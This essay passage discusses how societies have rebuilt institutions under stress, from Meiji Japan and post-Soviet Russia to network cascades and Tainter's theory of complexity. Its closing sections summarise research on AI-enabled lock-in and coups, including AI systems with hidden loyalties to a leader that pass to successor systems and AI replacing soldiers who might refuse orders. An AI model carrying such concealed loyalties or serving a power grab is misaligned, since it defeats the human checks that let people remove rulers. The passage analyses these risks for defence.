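But all these recipients lived in an economy with plenty of jobs, and the money came from outside the trial. Nobody has tested what happens when a large share of a country's people lose their jobs at once and have to be supported by what everyone else produces. A trial with scattered recipients also can't show whether payments prevent unrest.

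Tax revenue may be the harder problem, because governments tax wages more heavily than profits. The table shows a hypothetical country that taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 15 per cent, and where wages fall from 60 to 40 per cent of output.

| Situation | Output | Tax on wages | Tax on profits | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Wage share falls, output unchanged | 100 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
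| Wage share falls, output grows by half | 150 | 18 | 13.5 | 31.5 |
| The same, but companies report two thirds of profits abroad | 150 | 18 | 4.5 | 22.5 |

Growth could pay for generous support for displaced workers, but only where a government can tax the profits. English parishes supported the poor by taxing land and buildings, which owners could not move abroad. A country that uses AI but owns little of it would be more like a parish whose weavers had lost their work to a mill in the next county, which the parish could not tax.

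The other difficulty is that those with money may lose their reasons to go on paying for relief. In 1683 the judge Sir Matthew Hale recommended relief partly because, among many poor people, "the Rich cannot long or safely continue to be wealthy". Farmers also wanted labourers to survive the winter and bring in the harvest. AI could weaken both motives, just as it could weaken the threat of a strike. Workers' bargaining power would then fall along with revenue from taxes on wages, just when more people needed help. Parliament cut relief in 1834 even though the poor had held a legal right to it for 233 years, and hardly any of them could vote.

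One precaution is to set the rules for aid before job losses begin. American unemployment insurance automatically extends benefits when a state's unemployment rises past a set level, and legislators could write a similar trigger for AI. Another precaution is to give people property instead of a benefit. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built from oil revenue. But when oil prices fell, the governor halved the 2016 dividend to save money, and the state's highest court ruled that he could.

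## How fast societies have rebuilt their institutions

Japan's government also gave people property in place of a yearly payment when, in 1876, it replaced the stipends of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, with government bonds. Japan had then been a unified state for only five years. Qing China faced the same foreign navies but attempted no reforms as broad as Japan's until 1901, and the dynasty fell eleven years later. In the late 20th century, Russia and China both moved from central planning towards markets, Russia much faster and with far more early deaths.

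### Japan from 1868 to 1877

Before 1868 the shogun, the most powerful of Japan's lords, directly ruled about 15 per cent of the country. Some 260 other lords ruled their own domains, with separate armies, taxes and laws. Japan had no national treasury or army, according to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018). In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and in the 1860s Western ships shelled two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Choshu. In 1868 the two domains and their allies overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name, in a civil war that killed about 8,000 people. The victors had promised to drive out the foreigners but copied them once in power.

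| Year | Reform | Who lost | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | Lords return their domains to the emperor | Lords | Posts as governors and a tenth of the domain's revenue |
| 1871 | Prefectures replace the domains | Lords | They kept their incomes, and the state took over the domains' debts |
| 1872 | Compulsory schooling | Farm families, who needed their children's work | A shorter requirement from 1880 |
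| 1873 | Conscription | Samurai, and the families of conscripts | Nothing |
| 1873 | Land tax of 3 per cent of land value | Farmers | Title deeds, and a lower rate from 1877 |
| 1876 | End of stipends and of the right to wear swords | Samurai | Bonds |

The new leaders brought several thousand of their own troops to Tokyo before they abolished the domains. They ended the stipends only after they had a conscript army, because the samurai had been the only people trained to fight.

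The terms of the bonds favoured the poorer samurai. The largest stipends became bonds worth five years' income at 5 per cent interest, which paid a quarter of the old stipend each year. The smallest became bonds worth 14 years' income at 7 per cent, which paid 98 per cent of it. But the government had already cut the stipends before the conversion, and by 1880 the price of rice had roughly doubled while the interest stayed the same. Holders could also use their bonds to found banks. Lords and samurai soon supplied most of the capital for about 150 new banks, which gave them a reason to want the new order to last.

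Many samurai were dissatisfied, and in 1877 tens of thousands of them rebelled in Satsuma under Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the revolution of 1868. The conscript army defeated them in about eight months, and some 6,000 men died on each side. The war cost the government most of a year's revenue. The government printed money to pay for it, which caused much of the inflation that reduced the real value of the bonds.

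Farmers paid for most of this through the land tax. In 1873 and 1874 they revolted against the tax, the schools and conscription, partly because of rumours that officials were draining people's blood and sending it along the telegraph wires to foreigners. Some 1870s risings involved as many as 100,000 people. The government executed the leaders, but as Koyama and colleagues point out, it also made concessions. It cut the land tax to 2.5 per cent and later reduced compulsory schooling from eight years to three.

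Japan had no national parliament until 1890, and only about 1 per cent of the population could vote in the first election. The 1889 constitution put the army under the emperor instead of the cabinet, and in the 1930s officers used this independence to pull the country into war. The reforms kept Japan from becoming a colony, but also helped it colonise Taiwan and Korea.

### Why China changed more slowly

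The Qing dynasty began its reforms in 1861, earlier than Japan. Its officials built arsenals, shipyards, modern fleets and foreign-language schools, but did not reform landholding or the civil service examinations. In 1877, China's first working railway, 14.5 kilometres long, was torn up amid local unrest.

China's defeat by Japan in 1895 persuaded many people that it had to change. In 1898 the young emperor issued a series of reform decrees, but after about a hundred days his aunt, the Empress Dowager Cixi, confined him to a palace and had six reformers executed. In 1901, after another foreign invasion, the court announced reforms much like Japan's. In 1905 it abolished the civil service examinations, which had been the main route to office for a vast number of educated men. They got nothing comparable to the bonds Japan had given the samurai. The court also created provincial assemblies.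 When soldiers mutinied in Wuchang in 1911, the provinces declared independence through these assemblies, and the dynasty fell the next year.

Koyama and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the size of the two countries and the directions enemies could come from. In their model, an army gets weaker with distance from its base, and its cost rises with the square of its strength. Suppose that holding a frontier takes a strength of 4, and that an army loses 1 for each unit of distance. If a country's two frontiers are 2 units apart, one army in the middle needs a strength of 5 and costs 25, while two frontier armies cost 16 each, or 32 in all, so the country is better off united. If the frontiers are 10 units apart, the central army needs a strength of 9 and costs 81, while the two frontier armies still cost 32.

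For centuries China's main threat had come from the northern steppe, and one government with its capital near that frontier could deal with it. After 1842 Britain and France threatened the coast while Russia threatened the north. The court let provinces raise their own armies and taxes, first to fight the Taiping rebellion and then to defend the coast. In Japan the same kind of threat made the domains' 260 small armies look wasteful.

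In the model, a government that already reaches every district of a small country can also carry out reforms there, such as running schools and collecting a new tax, at little extra cost, while China's government, which had few officials in the countryside, would have had to build local administration first. China's leaders therefore disagreed about whether reform was worth the expense.

This explains well why Japan's leaders agreed with one another more than China's did. It is less convincing on why China had to decentralise, because each government in the model has a single base, whereas a real government can keep two armies. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not explain who would win Japan's civil war or whether the reforms would work.

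Other differences probably mattered too. *Asia's Little Divergence* (Sng and Moriguchi, 2014) traces the gap in state capacity to before 1850, when Japan already had higher taxes and more public services. Japan had no equivalent of the Taiping rebellion, which by most estimates killed at least 20 million people. The Qing rulers were Manchus, a small minority who had reason to fear strong Chinese governors, whereas Japan's reformers were mostly samurai administrators like the men they replaced. Japan was also about the size of the European states it copied. China's Jiangsu province alone had 44 million people in 1850, nearly twice as many as the United States, so nobody could be sure that Western institutions would work on China's scale.

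### Russia after 1991

The Russian government freed most prices on 2 January 1992, a week after the Soviet Union ceased to exist, and consumer prices rose about 26-fold within the year. That autumn it began giving every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and by the middle of 1994 it had privatised most of Russian industry. The reformers wanted to move before the Communists could return to power. They let managers and workers buy 51 per cent of their company's shares cheaply, to win over the people who could have stopped privatisation.

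In Russia, male life expectancy fell from 63.4 years in 1991 to 57.4 in 1994, and female life expectancy fell from 74.2 to 71.1 (Brainerd, 2021, *Mortality in Russia Since the Fall of the Soviet Union*). The death rate rose most among people of working age, although such crises usually kill the very young and the very old. It more than doubled for men aged 35 to 44. Most of the additional deaths were from heart disease, strokes, accidents, murder and suicide. People born at the start of the transition from communism grew up more than a centimetre shorter than those born just before or after.

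Researchers largely agree that the immediate causes were drinking and stress. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how state controls on alcohol disappeared almost overnight, while people were losing their jobs or going without wages. Vodka became 77 per cent cheaper relative to other goods between 1990 and 1994. Brainerd finds that studies have mostly ruled out pollution, hunger and worse medical care.

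### Whether privatisation was to blame

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, compared post-communist countries between 1989 and 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it had transferred at least a quarter of its large state companies within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in deaths among working-age men. The association was not significant in countries where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to an organisation such as a church or trade union. Stuckler and colleagues suggested that privatisation increased deaths mainly by causing unemployment.

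Other economists soon disputed the result. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, used the same data and concluded that the claim does not hold. A reply in the *Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), made three corrections. It measured privatisation the way the original article had said it would, allowed a year or two for any effect to appear, and controlled for each country's long-term trend in mortality. Any one of these corrections weakened the link between privatisation and mortality, and any two removed it. Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, also found no evidence in Russia's regions that privatisation had raised mortality.

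Evidence also weighs against unemployment as the explanation. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, Earle reports that privatised companies in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine did not systematically cut jobs. The data cover nearly every manufacturing company these countries inherited from socialism. In Russia, privatised companies employed slightly more people than they would have without privatisation, because productivity fell by more than output.

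*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence that rapid privatisation raised mortality. The study compared 20 Russian towns that each depended on one company. In the ten "fast" towns the company had sold at least 90 per cent of its shares within two years, and in the ten "slow" towns less than half. The two groups had been similar in 1991 in income, pollution, health care and mortality. Interviewers asked residents about their parents, siblings and partners. Of the men in the fast towns, 10.6 per cent had died by the end of 1998, compared with 9.3 per cent in the slow towns. After adjustment for age, education, drinking and other differences, mortality was 13 per cent higher in the fast towns (95 per cent interval 1 to 26 per cent). There was no such gap before 1992 or among relatives who lived elsewhere.

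The study also suggests a cause other than layoffs. Soviet companies had provided housing, clinics, canteens and nurseries, and many stopped when they became private. Town councils were supposed to take over but did not have the money.

In *Privatisation and mortality in Russia*, Vlassov and Vishnevsky (2017) question whether slow privatisation kept people alive. They argue that the government at first banned the sale of some companies, and that the towns where those companies operated kept privileged supplies for longer. Those supplies might have kept people alive instead. Healthy young people may also have left the towns that privatised quickly.

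Another explanation starts in 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev restricted the sale of alcohol. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2012), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, estimate that this prevented about 400,000 deaths a year. When the restrictions lapsed, many of the drinkers they had saved died. Deaths fell most during the campaign, and rose most afterwards, in the regions that had drunk most before 1985. Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021), in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*, reply that this pattern disappears when they separate the Far East from the rest of Russia. But they chose which regions to separate partly by checking which ones influenced the result most, which makes the test less convincing.

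Even if the finding from the 20 towns is right, the speed of privatisation explains only a small part of the crisis. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* reports that premature deaths among Russian men rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994. A 13 per cent increase on the 1990 figure would be about 145 deaths per 100,000, or a fifth of the rise. Fast reform also did not have the same effect everywhere. Poland freed most of its prices on a single day in 1990, and Czechoslovakia gave out vouchers as Russia did, but men in both Poland and the Czech Republic were living longer by 1994 than in 1990. The Russian state failed in more ways at once. It lost control of alcohol, could not pay wages on time and left nobody to run the company clinics.

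### Two prices for the same steel

China began its reforms in 1978 without abolishing central planning. Villages still had to deliver a fixed quota of grain to the state but could sell the rest, and by the mid-1980s the same rule applied to much of industry. Economists call this dual-track reform.

Suppose a steel mill has to deliver 100 tonnes to state factories at 600 yuan a tonne, and the market price is 1,200 yuan. If the government freed the price, those factories would pay 60,000 yuan more, and some might close. Under the dual track, they still get their 100 tonnes at the old price. If the mill makes another 20 tonnes, it can sell them to anyone, including new private companies outside the plan, for 24,000 yuan. Each additional tonne earns 1,200 yuan, so the mill has the same reason to expand as it would in a full market. If output grows by 10 per cent a year while the quota stays the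 same, the plan's share of output falls from 100 to 39 per cent in ten years.

Lau, Qian and Roland (2000) call this *Reform without Losers*. In *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*, they say it works only if the original plan is feasible and the state keeps enforcing it. Without enforcement, the mill will sell the state's 100 tonnes on the market as well. Che and Facchini, in *Dual Track Reforms*, add that where state control is incomplete, traders can exploit price differences over time and leave others worse off.

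People with connections made large gains. Bramall argues in *Chinese Transition Paths* that much of China's wealth inequality began with people who bought at plan prices and sold at market prices. In the example above, an official who obtained the right to 100 tonnes could make 60,000 yuan, about fifty years' pay for an urban worker in 1985. Anger at such profiteering helped bring protesters to Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the army killed at least several hundred people when it cleared the protesters from Beijing. The losers from reform came later, when state companies laid off more than 20 million workers around the end of the 1990s. By then there were many more private employers to hire them.

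Chinese life expectancy kept rising throughout, but Russia could hardly have followed the same course in 1992. About 70 per cent of Chinese workers were farmers in 1978, so new factories could hire from the villages while the old ones kept their staff. In Russia only about one worker in seven was in farming, and nearly everyone already worked for the state. The Soviet plan had also broken down, and a government can run a market alongside a plan only while it can still enforce the plan. From 1988 Gorbachev had allowed private cooperatives, many of which bought goods at state prices and resold them, while companies increasingly ignored their state orders.

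### When there is no model to copy

The clearest practical lesson is to find out what else an institution does before replacing it. A Soviet tractor factory, for example, might also run the local clinic. In the United States, about half the population gets health insurance through an employer. If AI eliminated jobs quickly, many people would lose their insurance along with their wages, so it would help to separate insurance from employment beforehand.

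Compensating people who can block a reform also seems to work, but the result depends on what they receive. Japan's lords lost their armies and received an income, while Russian managers got control of their companies, which many then stripped of assets. Such compensation also doesn't reach the people hurt most. Japanese farmers had little power to block the reforms, and their taxes paid the interest on the samurai's bonds, much as Russian serfs had paid for their own land under Alexander II.

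Japan saved much time by copying foreign institutions. In December 1871 about half of its leading ministers left for America and Europe, and most were away for well over a year. Japan modelled its navy on Britain's and its first modern army on France's, then switched the army to the German model after Germany defeated France. Russia's reformers also had Western models, but laws on shareholders' rights were of little use without courts to enforce them.

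A society entering a technological singularity would have no more advanced society to copy. It could instead try changes on a small scale, as China did. Farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided up their collective's land in 1978, and by 1983 nearly every village in China had adopted household farming. But crops and tools changed little over those five years. Similarly, the railways and schools that Japan's ministers had seen abroad were still worth copying when they came home. If officials spent as long abroad studying how other countries manage AI, the systems they studied might be mostly out of use by the time they returned.

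## Spare capacity, separable parts and simpler institutions

Trying a reform in one village first, as China did with household farming, limits the harm if the reform fails, as long as the failure doesn't spread. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, a software fault kept operators from noticing, and within hours about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. How far a failure spreads depends on how many other parts of the system it reaches and how likely each is to fail in turn.

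### How one failure becomes many

Suppose that each unit that fails, such as a bank or a power station, has links to k others and brings down each of them with probability p. One failure then causes kp more on average, those cause (kp)², and so on. If kp is below 1, the average number of units lost, including the first, is

1 + kp + (kp)² + … = 1/(1 − kp)

If kp is above 1, each round of failures is on average larger than the last, and the cascade can grow until it runs out of units. The table shows the results for p = 0.12.

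| Links per unit (k) | kp | Average units lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 10 | 1.20 | No limit |

Going from four links to six adds less than two units to the average loss. Going from six to eight multiplies the average loss by seven, and at ten links it has no limit. People who have added links for years without trouble may therefore get no warning that the next few are dangerous.

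A run of small failures is also poor evidence that a system is safe. A cascade dies out if each of the ten neighbours either survives or fails and starts a cascade that itself dies out. The probability q of this satisfies q = (0.88 + 0.12q)¹⁰, which gives about 0.66. Even with ten links, about two out of three failures stay small, and the chance that five in a row stay small is 12 per cent.

The calculation assumes that all units have the same number of links, that each link leads to a unit the cascade has not yet reached, that failures are independent, and that nobody repairs units or cuts links. In real networks, a few hubs have far more links than the rest, which helps failures spread. A shared cause can also make many units fail even if they are not linked. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, though the fault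 did not spread from one computer to another. If most hospitals and banks relied on the same AI model, a flaw in it could similarly disrupt them all at once.

### Modules, spares and reserves

A modular system consists of groups with few links between them, and this structure offers good protection only if the separation is strict. Suppose a cascade destroys a whole group of 100 units, and each link out of the group leads to a different group and brings it down with probability 0.12. For each destroyed group to bring down fewer than one other on average, its 100 units can have at most eight outside links in total. With eight links, the average cascade would still destroy 25 groups, while with four it would destroy about two.

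Redundancy means having a spare that can take over, which lowers p. If every unit has a backup that works nine times out of ten, p falls from 0.12 to 0.012, and with ten links per unit the average cascade is 1.1 units. But the backup has to survive whatever disabled the original. At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut the nuclear plant off from the grid, the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

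Reserves lower p for a limited time. After the same earthquake interrupted its supplies, Toyota had its suppliers keep two to six months' worth of computer chips. When a worldwide shortage began in late 2020, Toyota kept its factories running while rivals cut production. By September 2021, however, it had to cut its planned output by 40 per cent.

All three measures cost money in good years, and a company without reserves can undercut one that has them. Banks, for example, tend to hold less capital than is good for the system unless regulators require more.

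### The same links carry help

Texas has its own electricity grid with few connections to the rest of the country, so the blackout of 2003 could not reach it. In February 2021 extreme cold shut down many of the state's power plants, and with so few connections Texas could import very little electricity. Millions of people lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, show that the size of a shock determines whether links between banks help or harm. In their model, banks owe one another money but must first pay depositors and others with a prior claim. If a bank normally earns *a* and owes these creditors *v*, it has *a* − *v* to spare. Together, *n* banks have *n*(*a* − *v*) to spare, which is the threshold between small and large shocks.

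Suppose ten banks each have 5 million to spare, so the threshold is 50 million. They owe one another large sums, and one of them suffers a loss.

| Network | Loss of 32 million | Loss of 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank owes every other | 1 bank fails | 10 fail; depositors lose 10 million |
| Ring, in which each bank owes only the next | 6 fail | 10 fail; depositors lose 10 million |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 fail; depositors lose 7 million | 5 fail; depositors lose 35 million |

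In the fully linked network, nine banks share the smaller loss and each can bear its part. The cascade formula leaves out this effect because it keeps p the same as links are added, whereas here each additional creditor reduces everyone's share. If the loss is greater than all the spare money in the system, sharing it makes every bank fail. Dividing the banks into separate groups then saves half of them, but the depositors of the failed half lose more.

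The model is simple, with identical banks that can't call in their loans when they get nervous. But a technological singularity would probably bring large and unfamiliar shocks, and the model gives a reason to want separable parts when that happens. Links that operators can cut in an emergency would be better still, because they could carry help the rest of the time.

### Tainter's falling returns

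Spares, reserves and emergency switches need rules and people to look after them. The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter thinks that a society can ruin itself by adding such things. In *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006), he defines complexity as more specialised roles and more organisation. Societies add it to solve problems, and usually it works. But people choose the solutions that need the fewest resources first, so each new one tends to need more resources for the same benefit. Eventually a society uses so much to maintain itself that it has little left for a crisis.

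Some of his evidence is convincing. In the Soviet Union in 1924, each of the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by 14.5 per cent, the third by 8 per cent and each of the next three by 4 or 5 per cent. His figures on American health care are weaker. He divides life expectancy by the share of national output spent on health, and finds that this ratio fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1930 and 1982. But people already lived for decades when little was spent on medicine, so the ratio falls as spending rises even if every additional dollar adds the same amount of life.

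Tainter's main historical case is the Western Roman Empire. After the wars of the third century nearly destroyed the empire, the emperors doubled the army, raised taxes and dictated people's occupations. This preserved the state but brought in no new wealth, and peasants abandoned their land to escape the taxes. European states after 1500 also spent more and more on armies for little lasting gain, but they could sustain this spending with the produce of colonies and later with coal and oil. He attributes much of this to luck.

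AI might be a similar windfall, because it makes research and paperwork cheaper. But if governments used the savings to write rules that only AI could administer, officials would have no simpler system to return to when the AI failed.

Tainter's critics object to both his terms and his cases. A reader's review of his 1988 book in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* points out that he uses "complexity" loosely, for anything from farming to scientific research. Haldon, Chase and colleagues (2020) argue that using the word "collapse" reduces generations of experience to a single event. The Ottoman and Spanish empires declined over two or three centuries, and historians, who have good records of both, rarely call it collapse. The objection is fair, but a slow decline could still have the cause Tainter proposes.

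Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, support Tainter's theory with a model of society as a chain of energy stocks, one of which they call bureaucracy. In some versions of the model, the society declines fast enough to count as a collapse. The model makes the theory more precise, but it is not evidence that Rome fell for this reason. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) adds that the societies Tainter studied were much smaller and simpler than today's world economy, and that by his own account innovation can postpone the fall in returns. We therefore can't use the theory to predict when a modern society would be in danger.

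### What the Eastern Empire gave up

Tainter's example of a society that survived by becoming simpler is the Eastern Roman Empire in the seventh century. The emperor Heraclius halved military pay in 616, during the war with Persia. Around 659, after the Arabs had taken Syria and Egypt, the government halved it again but still could not pay its troops. According to Tainter, it gave soldiers land to support themselves in return for hereditary service, and merged the civil administration of the provinces into the army. The soldiers fought better because they were defending their own farms.

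The state survived, but several generations lived in a poorer and more dangerous country. Cities across Anatolia shrank to fortified hilltops, few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic, and writers produced little besides lives of saints. Arab armies raided Asia Minor nearly every year for two centuries, and thousands of people hid in underground cities. Generals gained power, and one of them, Leo III, seized the throne in 717. Most of the expansion that Tainter credits to the reforms came after 840, about 180 years after the second pay cut.

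Historians also dispute how much the simplification explains. The earliest surviving laws on soldiers' land date from the tenth century, so the government may never have handed out land as Tainter describes. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *The Empire That Would Not Die* (2016), a review of the historian John Haldon's book, gives a fuller explanation. Shared Orthodox belief tied people to the emperor, and local elites had reasons to keep the tax system and the army going. Farmers grew proportionately more grain and kept more animals, which helped supply the troops. The mountains of Anatolia and civil wars among the Arabs also helped. Preserving some of its capacities, above all the ability to collect taxes, may have mattered as much to the empire's survival as simplifying.

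A modern state could hardly copy the whole strategy, because most people in the seventh century already grew their own food, while a soldier or nurse today would starve without shops and lorries. But the state can keep simpler ways of doing particular jobs. After hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations, switched the equipment by hand and restored the supply within about six hours.

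### Whether frequent setbacks make societies tougher

Experience of earlier crises might also help people survive the next one. Riris, Silva and colleagues tested this in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024) by comparing 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used radiocarbon dates (more than 40,000, according to The New York Times, 2024). Archaeologists treat the number of dated remains from a period as a rough measure of its population, because a larger population burns more wood and leaves more rubbish.

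Riris and colleagues found 154 downturns, periods when this measure was well below the growth they expected. The median downturn lasted 98 years. They scored each one from the level at its start (b), its lowest level (x) and the level at its end (e):

Resistance = 1 − 2|b − x|/(b + |b − x|)

Resilience = 2|b − x|/(|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

If the measure falls from 100 to 60 and is back at 90 by the end, resistance is 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. Both scores were higher where downturns were more frequent. Frequency accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent of that in resilience. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors learned how to cope and passed the knowledge on. *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* reports that forests also regrew faster where disturbances had been more frequent, but warns that modern human damage may work differently.

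Riris and colleagues' measure of frequency has a serious problem. They numbered the downturns in each region in order, then divided each downturn's number by its length. A region's fifth downturn therefore scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 500, even if the same four downturns came before it. This makes short downturns count as frequent ones. A population probably has less time to fall far in a short downturn, so the calculation itself may produce part of the result. Later downturns also get higher numbers, so anything that improved over the millennia, such as food storage, could produce the same pattern.

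The data have other limits. The study left out regions without downturns, so it offers no comparison with steadier populations, and 65 of the 154 downturns have no clear cause. Researchers also disagree about whether radiocarbon dates track population at all. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions*, which uses the method, notes that researchers have criticized it almost as widely as they have used it.

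Riris was reluctant to draw advice from the results, and Haldon told The New York Times that such long-term patterns are "not going to help us at present". If frequent setbacks do make societies tougher, they can do so only when people survive them and the next crisis resembles the last. A society that went through a century of technological change in a decade might have no chance to learn this way.

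### A World of Views

In *A World of Views*, Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum say they want a society that would gain from shocks. They call such a society "antifragile", a word they take from Nassim Taleb. Their model is evolution. Most species die out, but each extinction does little harm to life as a whole, and a useful feature can spread to countless descendants.

Veitas and Weinbaum describe a future society in which people would form communities around shared worldviews instead of territory. People could belong to several communities at once and leave whenever they liked. Each worldview would consist of separable modules, such as beliefs and practices, which other communities could copy. Nation states would disappear. Temporary coalitions would do the work of government, and if one broke up, others would take over its tasks. Veitas and Weinbaum reject a world government because it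 would only add another layer of control. They would start with digital currencies, online direct democracy, local energy production and schools that teach negotiation.

They argue that tightly connected systems are fragile and that variety limits the damage. Acemoglu and colleagues support this for large shocks but contradict it for small ones. Nazaretyan's redundant variety rule suggests a similar conclusion, but it also has little evidence behind it.

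The analogy with evolution is more troubling, because life in general survives while most of its variants die out. Veitas and Weinbaum compare the search for a good future to a lost ship sending out small boats in different directions. If each of 20 boats has a 10 per cent chance of finding land, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will, but on average 18 crews find nothing. They admit that their vision does not promise a "peaceful and safe world for every individual".

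Their best evidence is open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 it ran about 51 per cent of the world's web servers. This shows that people without a common employer can build something complicated and reliable. But failure is more dangerous in a water supply, where it can kill people, than in a software project, where it usually wastes some of the programmers' spare time. Freedom to copy what works may also reduce variety, and if half the world's servers run the same program, they share its flaws. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a bug in another open-source program, OpenSSL, that had left about half a million websites open to attack.

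The proposal also needs a common platform to let the communities communicate and to keep basic conditions secure for all of them. If the platform failed, every community would be affected, and whoever ran it would have great power over the rest. Veitas and Weinbaum acknowledge that a single person may be able to build a lethal biological agent, but they do not explain how loose coalitions would stop someone who refused to join any.

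They call their conclusion "informed speculation" and offer no data or model to support it. Research on networks partly supports their case for modules and variety, but there is almost no evidence for their larger claim that only a society organised this way could cope with accelerating change.

Governments can try several approaches to a problem at once, so a society doesn't have to abolish its government to benefit from variety. In 2020 the United States backed six COVID-19 vaccines that used three technologies. Regulators authorised two of them that December, while Sanofi and GSK had to postpone theirs because it produced too weak an immune response in older people. The government had committed billions of dollars before anyone knew which vaccines would work, which a loose coalition of volunteers could hardly have done.

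## Keeping power gained in a crisis from becoming permanent

A government can also use a crisis to make itself very hard to remove. In September 1930, less than three weeks after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic, a hurricane destroyed much of Santo Domingo. He declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and rebuilt the city, which he later named after himself. Dominicans recovered from the hurricane, but they could not vote Trujillo out, and he ruled until conspirators, including men from his own army, assassinated him in 1961.

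Most dictatorships end when the ruler dies, his own people turn on him, the army refuses to fire on a crowd, or a foreign power invades. If AI made all of these less likely, a society could come through a technological singularity with its people fed and its power stations running, but have no way to replace whoever was in charge at the time.

### What permanent rule would require

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do every relevant task at least as well as people can would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values, and an institution that enforces them, for millions of years. They claim only that this would be possible, and each step of their argument depends on its own assumption.

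| Step | How AI could do it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the values | Store an AI that understands them, or digital copies of the founders' minds, in many places | Designers can put the values they intend into an AI |
| Apply them to new situations | AI systems interpret the founding rules and consult the stored originals in doubtful cases | The systems stay loyal while they learn and build their successors |
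| Prevent revolt | AI does the work of officials, police and soldiers | No essential work is left to people who might refuse |
| Survive outside threats | Keep backups in many places and hold overwhelming military strength | One institution or alliance dominates the world |

Storage is the step that needs the least speculation. If each stored copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error each year, a single copy would last about 1,000 years on average. Now suppose there are seven copies, and a program compares them every year and restores the majority version. At least four would have to go wrong in the same year, which would happen about once in 29 billion years. This assumes that the errors are independent. A flaw in the program that compares the copies could corrupt them all at once, much as the CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in a day.

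Interpretation is much harder. American judges have been interpreting the ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791 and still disagree about what it forbids. A stored copy of an author's mind could answer some questions about what the author meant, but it might not understand a question about a technology invented centuries later. An AI that kept learning would understand the question, but what it learned might change how it read its instructions. Lock-in could still happen if designers failed to give the AI the values they intended, since the AI could use the same methods to preserve whatever goals it did have.

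A regime is permanent for the people who live under it if it outlasts them. If it has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a century is about 13 per cent. If AI removed nine tenths of that risk, the chance would rise to 82 per cent. The claim that AI could help a bad government outlive everyone who remembers anything else is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it could help one last millions of years, and it doesn't require perfect loyalty or perfect storage. But a regime that ruled only one country would still have to fear its neighbours, as Sparta did.

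### A coup that needs very few people

Seizing power has always taken many helpers, any of whom can refuse to take part or expose the plot. Suppose each participant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 63 per cent with 1,000 participants, but only 1 per cent with ten.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar build on this point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They expect AI to replace many of the people whose cooperation a coup now requires, and think a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company could be in a position to attempt one. One danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to an institution's leader instead of its rules. Another is a hidden loyalty that someone builds into AI systems before others adopt them. The loyalty could spread to later systems, because AI systems help to develop them. The last danger is that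 a small group has sole access to the most capable systems, for example for planning or cyberattacks, while everyone who might stop the group has only weaker ones.

A failed attempt at one-man rule in South Korea shows how much such attempts still depend on people who may be reluctant to help. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Staff piled furniture against the doors, and about two and a half hours after the announcement 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It found that the assembly had been able to vote in time because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines in place of those soldiers and police would not have held back unless someone had designed them to.

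No one has yet carried out a coup with AI, so the argument rests on what people expect AI to be able to do. Today's systems can write code and plan, but a government still needs people to hold a building or arrest a judge. The danger also depends on the gap between the plotters' AI and everyone else's. If the army, the courts and rival companies had systems of similar strength, AI might be as useful for exposing a plot as for carrying one out. But the gap could grow quickly if one company's AI began to do most of its own research.

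### When a government no longer needs its people

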